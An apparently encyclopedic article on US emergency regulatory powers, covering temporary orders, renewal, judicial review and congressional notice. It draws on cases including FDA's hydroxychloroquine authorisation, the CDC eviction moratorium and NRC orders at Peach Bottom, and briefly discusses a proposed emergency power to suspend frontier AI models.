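# Emergency regulatory powers over new technologies: temporary orders, renewal and notice to Congress

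## What an emergency regulatory power is

An emergency regulatory power is a statutory power to restrict or permit an activity faster than ordinary procedure allows, in response to an urgent danger. United States law includes such powers for epidemics, workplaces, nuclear plants and other areas, and in July 2026 members of the House of Representatives proposed one for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Usually, an official may act before the evidence is complete, but the action is temporary, the official must give reasons for it, and Congress must be notified.

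### How a regulator ordinarily acts

A federal agency needs statutory authority for everything it does. The President is in nearly the same position, because the Constitution grants the executive no general emergency powers. As Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, a President who wants extra authority in a crisis must generally get it from an act of Congress.

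Within the limits of its statute, an agency acts mainly through rules and orders. A rule binds a whole class, such as every manufacturer of infusion pumps. An order applies to a named party, for instance by granting or suspending a licence, imposing a penalty, or requiring one factory to stop. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, sets the default procedure for both. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through an informal procedure known as notice and comment, according to *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017). The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites comments from anyone interested, and then publishes a final text. The recipient of an order ordinarily gets notice and a hearing, where it can dispute the evidence, before the order takes effect.

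The last stage is judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted within the law. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a court hearing a case under the Administrative Procedure Act reviews only "final" agency action, meaning that the agency has completed its decision and that legal consequences follow from it. The judges consider whether the agency had authority, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because it ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. They do not substitute their own policy for the agency's, and they sometimes defer heavily to its technical predictions. But since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, courts owe the agency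 no deference on the meaning of the statute, and they decide for themselves what a word such as "imminent" means. Courts also limit the purposes for which an emergency clause can be used. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student loans, which the Secretary of Education had based on a power to waive or modify rules during an emergency.

This process can take years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that they took an average of seven years and nine months, with a range from 15 months to about 19 years. Standards with a timetable imposed by Congress or a court still took an average of four years and seven months.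 OSHA is unusually slow. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cited a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years at the average agency and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency.

An agency can act faster by issuing an order against a single company, but it usually needs an existing standard that the company has broken, and for a new technology there may be none. A broad statutory duty can fill part of the gap. OSHA, for example, can enforce a general requirement that workplaces be free of recognised hazards, and in 2009 it used that requirement to cite a major retailer after holiday crowds had crushed a worker to death.

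Agencies can also skip the usual notice and comment for "good cause". GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* examined 128 major expedited rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Of these, 55 responded to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of those 55. A rule issued faster this way still covers a whole class, and it need not expire.

### False alarms and late responses

A regulator with a dozen early reports that a new product hurts people can halt sales or wait for a proper study. If it halts sales and the reports are wrong, the maker loses revenue and customers go without something useful. If it waits and the reports are right, more people are harmed. With the same evidence, guarding harder against a false alarm makes a late response more likely, and vice versa. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather, and until it arrives the regulator has in effect chosen to wait.

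*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

Legislators have long responded to uncertainty by passing laws that expire. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces the practice to the colonial assemblies and argues that it suits newly recognised risks especially well. Gersen's main argument is that lawmakers who must decide again on a fixed date can use what has been learned since, so a poorly informed first decision is less likely to become permanent policy. An expiry date also helps when the public is frightened. People tend to overestimate dangers that are new, vivid or recent, and politicians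 can seldom wait for the fear to pass, but a temporary law lets them act at once and postpone the long commitment until it has had time to fade. Gersen allows that the bias can also run the other way, if the public had underestimated the danger before it struck. Finally, companies often understand a product better than legislators do, and a company that must return to them at renewal has some reason not to mislead them the first time.

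Gersen concedes that lawmakers may scrutinise a measure less because it is temporary. Where the first decision was probably right, an expiry date requires the extra work of a second decision and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good policy. Kysar (2011) disputes the informational case, arguing that sunset provisions (clauses that end a law on a set date) do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt, summarising research on American states in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds that such clauses work best when the threat of expiry is credible and somebody must actively choose renewal.

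This literature is mostly about laws and agencies that expire unless a legislature renews them, so it applies only partly to emergency orders. Renewing a federal statute takes both houses of Congress and, unless they override a veto, the President, while renewing an order may take only the signature of the official who issued it. The second look on which Gersen's argument depends is therefore much easier to complete for an order, and much easier to turn into a formality.

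### Restricting, permitting and declaring

Some emergency powers let an agency restrict or stop an activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, can order a licensee to stop work without first holding a hearing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House proposal on AI, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

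Other emergency powers let an official permit a product. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may authorise an unapproved drug or device in an emergency, and had done so more than a dozen times by 2019, for threats from anthrax to Ebola, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, revised 2019). A false alarm under such a power means that people took an unproven treatment for a threat that never came, and a late response means that sick people went without one that would have worked. The likely challengers also differ, because a company has good reason to sue over a ban on its product but little reason to sue over permission to sell it.

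A declaration, as distinct from an order, is a formal statement that an emergency exists. It makes other powers available but may restrict nobody by itself. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President must specify which powers the government will use, publish the proclamation and send it to Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. The Brennan Center for Justice identified 123 statutory powers that such a declaration can make available, 96 of them with no further condition.

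In response to COVID-19, the Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency under the Public Health Service Act on 31 January 2020, and President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. Together, the declarations let the Secretary waive certain requirements of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, because Congress had made that power depend on both. Neither declaration itself closed any businesses. An order, by contrast, names its recipient and changes that recipient's legal position when it takes effect.

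### The five parts of an emergency power

An emergency power to issue orders has five parts: the finding, the order, the time limit, review, and congressional notice. To see how they fit together, suppose a small company called Corvane has so far sold 20,000 headbands that treat migraine with magnetic pulses. In two weeks, hospitals report eleven seizures among users, and a full study would take four months. Suppose also that a statute lets the health regulator suspend sales of a device for 30 days if the device poses an imminent risk of serious injury.

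The regulator's chief official must make a written finding that explains why the facts meet the statute's conditions. The official has to connect the evidence to each condition, so stating that users have reported seizures is not enough. The official must also explain that seizures are serious injuries, that all eleven began within an hour of use, and that new buyers would face the same risk during the four months of study. The amount of proof the statute requires for this finding can determine whether officials ever use the power. OSHA can issue emergency temporary standards, but GAO found in 2012 that it had issued none since 1983 because officials had trouble assembling the evidence the law required.

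The order applies only to Corvane and requires the company to stop selling the headband and warn existing owners. Because it is an immediately effective order, it binds Corvane on service, before any hearing. It does not restrict rival makers or remove the 20,000 headbands already in people's homes.

**The time limit.** The order lapses after 30 days. The official may end it sooner (rescission) if, for example, engineers trace the seizures to another firm's faulty charger. The official may also extend it (renewal), ideally after making a new finding that accounts for the study's results so far. If Corvane loses $200,000 in sales each day, the limit caps its lost sales from a false alarm at $6 million unless the official renews the order. Five renewals would raise the figure to $36 million. A limit that is too short is also risky, because sales resume if the official misses the date while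 the danger persists.

**Review.** Corvane gets its hearing after the order, not before, and can present the charger evidence there. It can also sue, arguing that the finding was arbitrary or that eleven reports do not amount to an "imminent" risk. The regulator may reply that the suit is premature because an interim order is not yet a final decision, although the order has had legal consequences since the day it arrived. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so if the order lapses on day 30 before the judge has ruled, the case may be moot. Courts make an exception for defendants who stop only to escape judgment and could start again, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some federal appeals courts dismiss more readily when the defendant is a government body.

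Under this statute, the regulator must tell the responsible committees of Congress within a week that it has used the power and why. The notice reaches legislators while the order is still in force and gives them the facts they need to question the official, cut the agency's funds or amend the law. It does not suspend the order, and Corvane cannot rely on it in court.

### Frontier models, hosted access and weights

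A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence, able to write, program and answer expert questions without a separate system for each task. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. A Commerce Department official could raise that threshold by regulation, but the text gives no power to lower it. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute, so a dangerous model trained with less computation would stay outside the definition until Congress amended it. Few organisations can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. The best-known developers in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and those in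 China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI.

What an order can still achieve depends on how the developer released the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that turn an input into an output. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights, run them privately and retrain them, including in ways that remove the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider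 a significant barrier to casual misusers, though determined ones can find the weights elsewhere. An order to suspend a hosted model can cut off every customer at once. If the developer has already published the weights, the order still binds the developer, but the downloaded copies keep running, like the headbands Corvane had already sold.

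## Declaring a health emergency and authorising unproven products

### The public health emergency declaration

The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the COVID-19 declaration of 31 January 2020 under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary alone makes this decision, after consulting "such public health officials as may be necessary". The Secretary chooses these officials, and they have no veto. The Secretary must find that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or that such an emergency otherwise exists, as it might after a bioterrorist attack. Section 319 does not define a public health emergency or set a standard of proof.

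The test for a declaration also does not mention emergencies that are merely likely. But the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that plans for emergencies, says in its *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* that a Secretary may declare an emergency before the harm arrives, for instance while a hurricane is still at sea. A declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and the Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours.

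While the declaration lasts, the Secretary may take "such action as may be appropriate". The statute's examples of this broad power are grants, contracts and investigations into a disease, and ASPR reads the phrase as subject to the limits on the Secretary's other powers. A declaration mostly adds money, staff and relief from paperwork. The Secretary can spend from a Public Health Emergency Fund if Congress has put money in it, extend reporting deadlines, and hire up to 500 people outside the usual competitive process. Elsea and colleagues found 16 sections of the U.S. Code that a section 319 declaration can activate. One lets officials allow doctors to prescribe controlled drugs by telemedicine, and another requires makers of certain medical devices to warn the government about interruptions that could disrupt supply.

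A section 319 declaration does not override state licensing, so a doctor licensed in one state gains no right to practise in another. It also does not allow anyone to sell an unapproved drug, which requires a separate declaration by the Secretary under a different statute. The Secretary can release drugs from the national stockpile without a section 319 declaration.

### How emergency use authorisation works

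A company must ordinarily show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, lets the agency permit a drug, vaccine, test or other device before the company has done so. Congress passed it in 2003 for military emergencies and extended it to domestic and public health emergencies in 2004.

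Officials must make three decisions, in order, to authorise an unproven product. First, a cabinet secretary determines that a qualifying danger exists. The Secretary of Homeland Security can do so for a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, the Secretary of Defense for certain threats to the armed forces, and the HHS Secretary for a public health emergency that might affect national security or Americans living abroad. A formal finding that a particular agent is a "material threat" to the country also qualifies. Next, the HHS Secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations. FDA then decides on each product separately. For COVID-19 drugs, the determination came on 4 February 2020 and the declaration on 27 March, and FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on 28 March.

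A section 319 declaration would be a poor trigger for the power to authorise unproven products, because section 564 also covers military threats and emergencies that have not yet happened. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) points out that people would need drugs within a few hours of exposure after some kinds of attack. The agency may therefore authorise a product in advance. A separate declaration can also be narrower. The 27 March declaration, for example, covered drugs and biological products but not devices.

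Until 2013, the HHS Secretary could use the public health route only after determining under section 319 that an emergency existed, and any section 564 declaration expired after a year unless the Secretary renewed it. Congress removed both limits in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act. The Secretary can now rely on a "significant potential" for a public health emergency when no section 319 declaration is in force. The section 564 declaration then continues until the Secretary determines that the circumstances have ended, or until the product's approval status changes. Congress also required the Secretary to explain to the manufacturer in writing what obstacles remain to ordinary approval if an authorisation has lasted more than a year. This is a weaker check than the old one because the Secretary no longer has to decide each year whether to renew the declaration.

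**The criteria.** FDA must reach four conclusions before it authorises a product:

- The agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available. An approved drug in short supply does not count as available.

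Section 564 departs furthest from ordinary approval in the second conclusion. FDA describes "may be effective" as a lower level of evidence than the effectiveness standard for approval. The agency considers laboratory and animal results, along with clinical trial data "if available". The comparison of benefits and risks is similarly loose, because it includes potential benefits as well as known ones. A drug with a long safety record can therefore pass even if its benefit is speculative.

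When FDA authorises a wholly unapproved product, it must, as far as practicable, ensure that health workers and patients are told of the product's emergency status, its known benefits and risks, and how much remains unknown. Patients must also be told that they may refuse it. Manufacturers must keep records, and FDA must arrange for side effects to be monitored and reported. If the product is already approved for another disease, monitoring and record-keeping are optional conditions. Collecting data on whether a product works is optional in both cases. Nobody has to make or use an authorised product.

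An authorisation lasts until the declaration ends, unless FDA revokes it earlier because the emergency is over, the product no longer meets the criteria, or public health or safety otherwise requires it. FDA may revise the terms on the same grounds. Patients who have already started on an unapproved product may continue after the authorisation ends if their doctor finds it necessary.

Congress "committed to agency discretion" every action under section 564, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally bars courts from reviewing such actions. Outsiders must mostly rely on the notices FDA has to publish in the Federal Register, which give its reasons for each authorisation and revocation.

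### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine are closely related malaria drugs, and doctors also prescribe hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. By late March 2020, President Trump was promoting both for COVID-19. Sandoz had donated 30 million doses of hydroxychloroquine to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, according to Health Law Daily's *FDA Issues EUA For Hydroxychloroquine, Chloroquine For Coronavirus Treatment* (2020), which drew on Politico's reporting.

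On 28 March, at the request of another HHS agency, FDA authorised doctors to give the stockpiled drugs to adults and adolescents in hospital with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. FDA noted in its authorisation letter, *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020), that several countries already recommended the drugs based on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days later. In the memorandum attached to the revocation, FDA (2020) set out what it had known on each date.

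| Question | Evidence on 28 March | Evidence on 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Can a safe dose stop the virus? | Cell-culture studies suggested that it could | A reanalysis of those studies found it unlikely |
| Do patients clear the virus sooner? | A brief report on 100 patients in China, with an unspecified control, and a non-randomised French survey of 20 suggested that they did | A randomised trial of 150 patients found no difference |
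| Do fewer patients die? | No trial results | A large randomised trial found no benefit |
| What do treatment guidelines recommend? | China, Korea and others included the drugs; no national US guidelines existed | US guidelines did not recommend the drugs for hospital patients outside trials |
| Is it safe? | Both drugs had long records in other diseases, with known heart risks | FDA had found 109 reports of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal |

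In RECOVERY, a large trial that Oxford University ran in British hospitals, investigators randomly assigned 1,542 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 23.5% of the usual-care group had died. The difference could have been chance (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.26), so the trial did not show that the drug killed people. It did rule out any meaningful reduction in deaths, and the investigators stopped the hydroxychloroquine arm on 5 June.

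The safety reports are harder to interpret because most of the 109 patients were also taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. FDA also could not calculate how often the problem occurred, since nobody knew how many people had taken hydroxychloroquine. Only five of all the side-effect cases FDA reviewed, serious or not, were recorded as involving use under the authorisation.

The cell-culture studies measured the drug's concentration in the liquid around the cells, which should be compared with the concentration of free drug in a patient's plasma. Supporters of the drug had instead pointed to the high concentrations it reaches in lung tissue. When FDA's pharmacologists made the plasma comparison, in a review dated 15 May, they found that the authorised doses fell well short of an effective concentration and that doses large enough to work would be too toxic. FDA maintains that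 its March decision was reasonable on the information available at the time. The review weakens that defence, because the pharmacologists needed no new patient data and were largely correcting an interpretation of studies the agency already had.

Regulators also learned little from the authorisation itself. By 22 May, the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local health authorities, which did not report how many reached hospitals. Four days later, HHS had outcome reports on 1,763 patients. About 32% of them had died, but without a comparison group HHS could not tell whether the drug had helped or harmed them. The March letter had postponed outcome reporting until HHS set up a system for it, and few doctors filed reports once they became responsible for doing so. Gersen's case for temporary measures rests on the assumption that officials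 learn something before they decide again, but here they learned mainly from trials that would have run anyway.

Hydroxychloroquine stayed on the market after the revocation because FDA still approved it for other diseases. The authorisation had confined the stockpiled drug to hospital patients, and Citeline's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn's 'Move Fast, Course Correct'* reported that the HHS Secretary, Alex Azar, appeared to treat the revocation as opening the way to broader use, which risked undermining FDA's message.

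### Tests and vaccines

The same statutory wording governed tests and vaccines, but FDA required far less evidence for tests. Antibody (serology) tests check the blood for signs of a past infection, and a false positive can persuade people that they have some immunity when they have none. FDA's early policies let these and other COVID-19 tests reach the market quickly. The HHS inspector general found that some of them were "problematic" and that FDA had to take further action. FDA also agreed to accept every request for authorisation, and it received a record number, many of them low-quality and from developers who had never dealt with the agency.

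By the end of 2021, FDA had authorised more than 400 COVID-19 tests and sample collection devices, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). It had also chosen not to object when some laboratories used tests it had not yet reviewed. FDA later authorised some of these, refused others because of poor performance or inadequate data, and never reviewed the rest. It began phasing out unauthorised tests only in November 2021. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported GAO's finding that FDA had received more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests by the end of that year. These included false positives and false negatives, but we can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many tests people took.

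GAO mainly criticised FDA for having no policy on when to start and stop tolerating unreviewed tests. Without such a policy, tests of doubtful accuracy could stay in use long after enough authorised ones existed. GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its High-Risk List in January 2022, partly because of how the department had handled testing.

With vaccines, FDA was much stricter. In October 2020 it published guidance on the evidence it would need, including a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose in a large late-stage trial. Moderna's and Pfizer/BioNTech's vaccines had both entered such trials before FDA authorised them, and HSToday reported that researchers kept following the participants afterwards. The companies saved time in other ways. GAO found that they had combined trial phases or run them at the same time, and had started large-scale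 manufacturing before the results were in. If a vaccine had failed, the early manufacturing would have been wasted, but it would not have exposed people outside the trials to an ineffective product.

There is good reason to demand stronger evidence for a vaccine, because healthy people take it in enormous numbers and even a rare side effect can outweigh a modest benefit. A patient in hospital has more to gain from an uncertain drug. But FDA made that distinction itself, and the "may be effective" standard was broad enough to accept evidence from both a large randomised trial and a non-randomised survey of 20 patients. How well such a standard protects the public depends heavily on the agency that applies it.

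FDA's reasons for an authorisation also matter, and it did not always give them in full. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) examined the four authorisations for COVID-19 treatments up to that November and concluded that FDA's reasons had not always been clear. FDA routinely published its scientific reviews when it approved new drugs, but not when it authorised them for emergencies. Shortly before GAO's report appeared, FDA promised to publish its reviews of emergency authorisations too, with some redactions, according to FDAnews' *GAO Critiques Transparency of FDA's Emergency Use Authorizations*.

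### Whether speed was worth the errors

FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, favoured what Citeline called a "move fast, course correct" approach. On this view, a mistaken authorisation is tolerable if the agency withdraws it promptly, and 79 days is fast by the standards of drug regulation. This defence gets some support from the HHS inspector general's office, which described FDA's choices on testing as "calculated decisions" to make more tests available, often at some risk to their quality. FDA accepted weaker evidence partly because developers were struggling to obtain clinical samples.

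Some critics think FDA was still too cautious. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Improving the FDA* blames the agency for delays in authorising rapid tests, which were scarce in American shops shortly before the Omicron wave of December 2021. It recommends reconsidering whether developers need to run usability trials for these tests, and asks for an official report on the harm caused by FDA's delays. Such a report would address a gap in the official evaluations. Patients and doctors can report a faulty test, but people who caught the virus because they could not buy a test have nothing to report, so complaint counts will tend to make hasty authorisation look worse than delay.

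The case for speed is much stronger for tests than for hydroxychloroquine. Early in the pandemic, the alternative to an imperfect test was often no test, and a moderately accurate one could still help a hospital separate its patients. But doctors were already prescribing hydroxychloroquine widely before 28 March. FDA hoped the stockpile would ease shortages for people taking the drug for its approved uses and for researchers running trials. This was a real benefit, but it did not depend on the drug working against COVID-19, and FDA might have secured some of that benefit without endorsing the treatment.

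### The eviction moratorium

In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another HHS agency, used a different health power to ban some evictions, and landlords challenged the ban in court.

In March 2020, Congress banned evictions from some federally supported housing for 120 days. After that ban lapsed, the CDC issued its own, which protected tenants across the country who fell below an income limit and declared that they could not pay their rent. Landlords who disobeyed risked fines and up to a year in jail. The agency reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with relatives or into shelters and spread the virus there. Congress extended the order once, by a month, and the CDC then extended it several times.

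The CDC based its authority on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which dates from 1944 and requires no section 319 declaration. Its first sentence allows officials to make regulations they judge necessary to prevent communicable disease from spreading from abroad or between states. The second lists examples, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures". Officials had rarely used the section, and then mostly to quarantine people or ban the sale of animals that carry disease.

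A federal district judge ruled against the CDC's eviction moratorium in May 2021 but let it continue during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court voted five to four not to intervene. Justice Kavanaugh, who cast the fifth vote, thought the order unlawful but let it stand because it would expire in a few weeks. It expired on 31 July, and three days later the CDC issued a new one for counties with high rates of infection.

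On 26 August 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*, the Supreme Court ended the eviction moratorium by six votes to three. The majority read the first sentence of section 361 in light of the second, which lists measures that act directly on the disease by finding, isolating or destroying it. A ban on evictions affects infection only indirectly. The majority added that the order's scale would have counted against the CDC even if the text had been ambiguous, because the Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power of such economic and political significance. The order covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and intruded on landlord-tenant law, which traditionally belongs to the states. The Court also asked what limits the CDC's reading would leave on its power, and whether the agency could order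 free grocery deliveries for the sick or free computers for people working from home.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, dissented. They thought that the plain words of the statute's first sentence could cover a moratorium, and that the Court should not settle such a contested question without full briefing and argument while infections were rising. Their reading is attractive in an emergency because the legislators of 1944 could not have listed every measure that a later epidemic might require. Under the majority's approach, an agency that faces a new danger with an old and general statute can still take the kinds of measures the statute describes, but it needs new authority from Congress for anything much larger. The ruling came late for the landlords who had sued, because the moratorium had already been in force for almost a year, apart from a few days between orders.

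## Orders that take effect before a hearing

The landlords who sued over the eviction moratorium argued that the CDC had no authority to issue it. A company that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders to shut a reactor can seldom argue that, because the statute it is licensed under also lets the agency suspend the licence. The company is more likely to dispute whether the agency knew enough to act before hearing its side, and how soon it should get a hearing afterwards.

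### How the NRC issues an order

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act authorises the NRC to issue the orders it considers necessary to protect health and to minimise danger to life or property. Section 186 lets it revoke a licence for reasons including a false statement in the application, a failure to run the plant as the licence requires, and new facts that would have justified refusing the licence. When the NRC suspends, revokes or amends a licence, section 189 entitles anyone with an interest at stake to a hearing on request.

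The Administrative Procedure Act determines whether the agency may act before that hearing. It ordinarily requires an agency to warn a licensee in writing, and give it a chance to comply, before suspending or revoking a licence. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. In *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the NRC treats these exceptions as express authority for orders that take effect immediately. Its own rules have allowed such orders since 1962.

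An order that takes effect before a hearing can leave a plant open. In November 1983, the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were carrying out routine shutdowns by "scramming" control rods (inserting them at emergency speed) one at a time. It responded with an *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately*, which changed the terms of the licences without suspending them. Since 1991 the agency has also been able to issue orders to people who hold no licence. In 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant, from the nuclear industry for five years. It accused Geisen of deliberately helping to give the agency information known to be incomplete or inaccurate.

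The NRC's procedure is in 10 CFR 2.202, *Orders*. The order must allege the violations or describe the hazardous conditions on which the NRC relies, state what the agency will do about them, and specify the issues for a hearing. The NRC serves it on the licensee, who ordinarily has 20 days to file a written answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and to demand a hearing. Other people whom the order may harm have the same 20 days to ask for a hearing, but people who think the order is too weak usually cannot ask for one. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), a federal appeals court let the agency limit the hearing to whether its order should stand, which excluded the Massachusetts attorney general, who wanted stricter measures at the Pilgrim nuclear plant.

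The NRC can make an order effective immediately only if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it or that the violation was wilful. It must give its reasons, and the order then binds the recipient "pending further order".

The recipient can challenge the order's immediate effect before the full hearing by filing a motion to set it aside, which usually goes to a panel of judges from the agency's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. The recipient first submits affidavits or other evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff then have five days to reply, and they must persuade the judges that the evidence for the order is adequate and that it had to take effect immediately. The judges may hear live witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents. According to the NRC, the judges generally decide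 within 15 days. They cannot suspend the order in the meantime.

If the judges uphold the order's immediate effect, their decision is final agency action on that point, so the company can go to court. If they rule for the company, their decision goes to the commissioners who head the agency, and the order stays in force and the company remains shut until the commissioners say otherwise.

### What counts as adequate evidence

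The NRC's staff need only adequate evidence at this stage, not proof that their allegations are more likely true than false. In a 2005 case about Safety Light, a company that held licences for nuclear materials, the licensing board defined adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". The staff need evidence of that quality both that the licensee violated a requirement and that the violation was wilful or posed a risk requiring immediate action. When the NRC proposed the motion procedure in 1990, it compared the standard to probable cause, which is roughly what police need to make an arrest.

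An anonymous tip would normally not be enough evidence by itself, but it could be if several interviews confirmed it. Evidence of what someone did may also be inadequate if the charge depends on why they did it. The law-firm newsletter *Nuclear Employer Alert* describes an order against Joseph Shea, a Tennessee Valley Authority executive whom the NRC had accused of retaliating against a colleague. Shea pointed out that the company's lawyers and personnel department had been involved throughout, and argued that the NRC staff had no evidence that he deliberately intended to retaliate. The judges largely agreed and voted two to one to set aside the order's immediate effect.

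The Safety Light case shows how far the wilfulness ground can extend beyond emergencies. On 10 December 2004, NRC staff suspended two of Safety Light's licences with immediate effect because the company had not set aside enough money to clean up its site when operations ended. In *In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation* (2005), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board found adequate evidence of a wilful violation and refused to lift the suspension. The commissioners then intervened, which they called an "unusual step" in their order. They lifted the immediate effect on 22 February 2005, 74 days after the suspension began (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Lifts Immediate Effectiveness of Order Suspending License*, 2005).

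One argument for acting quickly against wilful violators, even when nobody is in immediate danger, is that the NRC cannot watch every control room and depends on licensees to tell it the truth. A licensee that breaks one rule on purpose may be hiding other violations. But the company lost the use of its licences before any hearing, even though a shortage of clean-up money is far from an urgent danger.

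Judge Farrar, who sat on the licensing board in Geisen's case, worried that the rule then seemed to require the recipient of an order to prove the order baseless, and to address the merits of the whole case, within 20 days. In 2015 the NRC amended the rule to make clear that its staff have the burden of persuasion. The recipient must still gather evidence within the same 20 days, without access to the agency's files.

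### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that control room operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty. An investigator spent the weekend interviewing people, and Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, later wrote that the interviews had established an immediate health and safety concern. On 31 March, Stello ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling and had to stay shut. (Stello signed as a senior staff official; the NRC's chairman has a separate emergency power.)

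According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), one or more of the plant's control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. Managers at every level of the plant either knew or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported testimony that, at least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at the same time. The company had also been warned. An inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and a year later the NRC fined the company for errors that the agency blamed partly on complacency.

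The company later identified nine problems from the order, none of which concerned faulty equipment. Stello reasoned that the managers had been unable to make their staff follow the rules, so the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that they would run the plant safely. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes the order's conclusion that "continued operation of the facility is an immediate threat". According to the order, Stello acted before the investigation was finished, "pending the development of other relevant information".

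A reactor with sleeping operators is dangerous even if every pump works, so the conclusion was reasonable. But letting the agency infer an immediate threat from a lack of assurance gives it a great deal of discretion. In the year of the order, GAO (1987) found that the NRC had no guidelines for utilities on when safety or management problems were severe enough to justify a shutdown. Twenty years later, as Lochbaum notes in a Union of Concerned Scientists publication, security guards were found asleep at the same plant and managers had again tolerated it, but the NRC neither closed the reactors nor fined anyone. Lochbaum concludes that the agency must have overreacted in one case or underreacted in the other. The comparison is imperfect, because operators control a running reactor while guards wait for an intruder who may never come, but the two responses still differed greatly.

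As a condition of restart, the order required the company to submit, for NRC approval, a detailed plan for running the plant safely and complying with every requirement. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the company sent its first plan in August 1987. In it, the company blamed the plant's problems on poor leadership there, a failure to train replacement operators in time, an outdated culture, and head office's slowness to see how serious the problems were.

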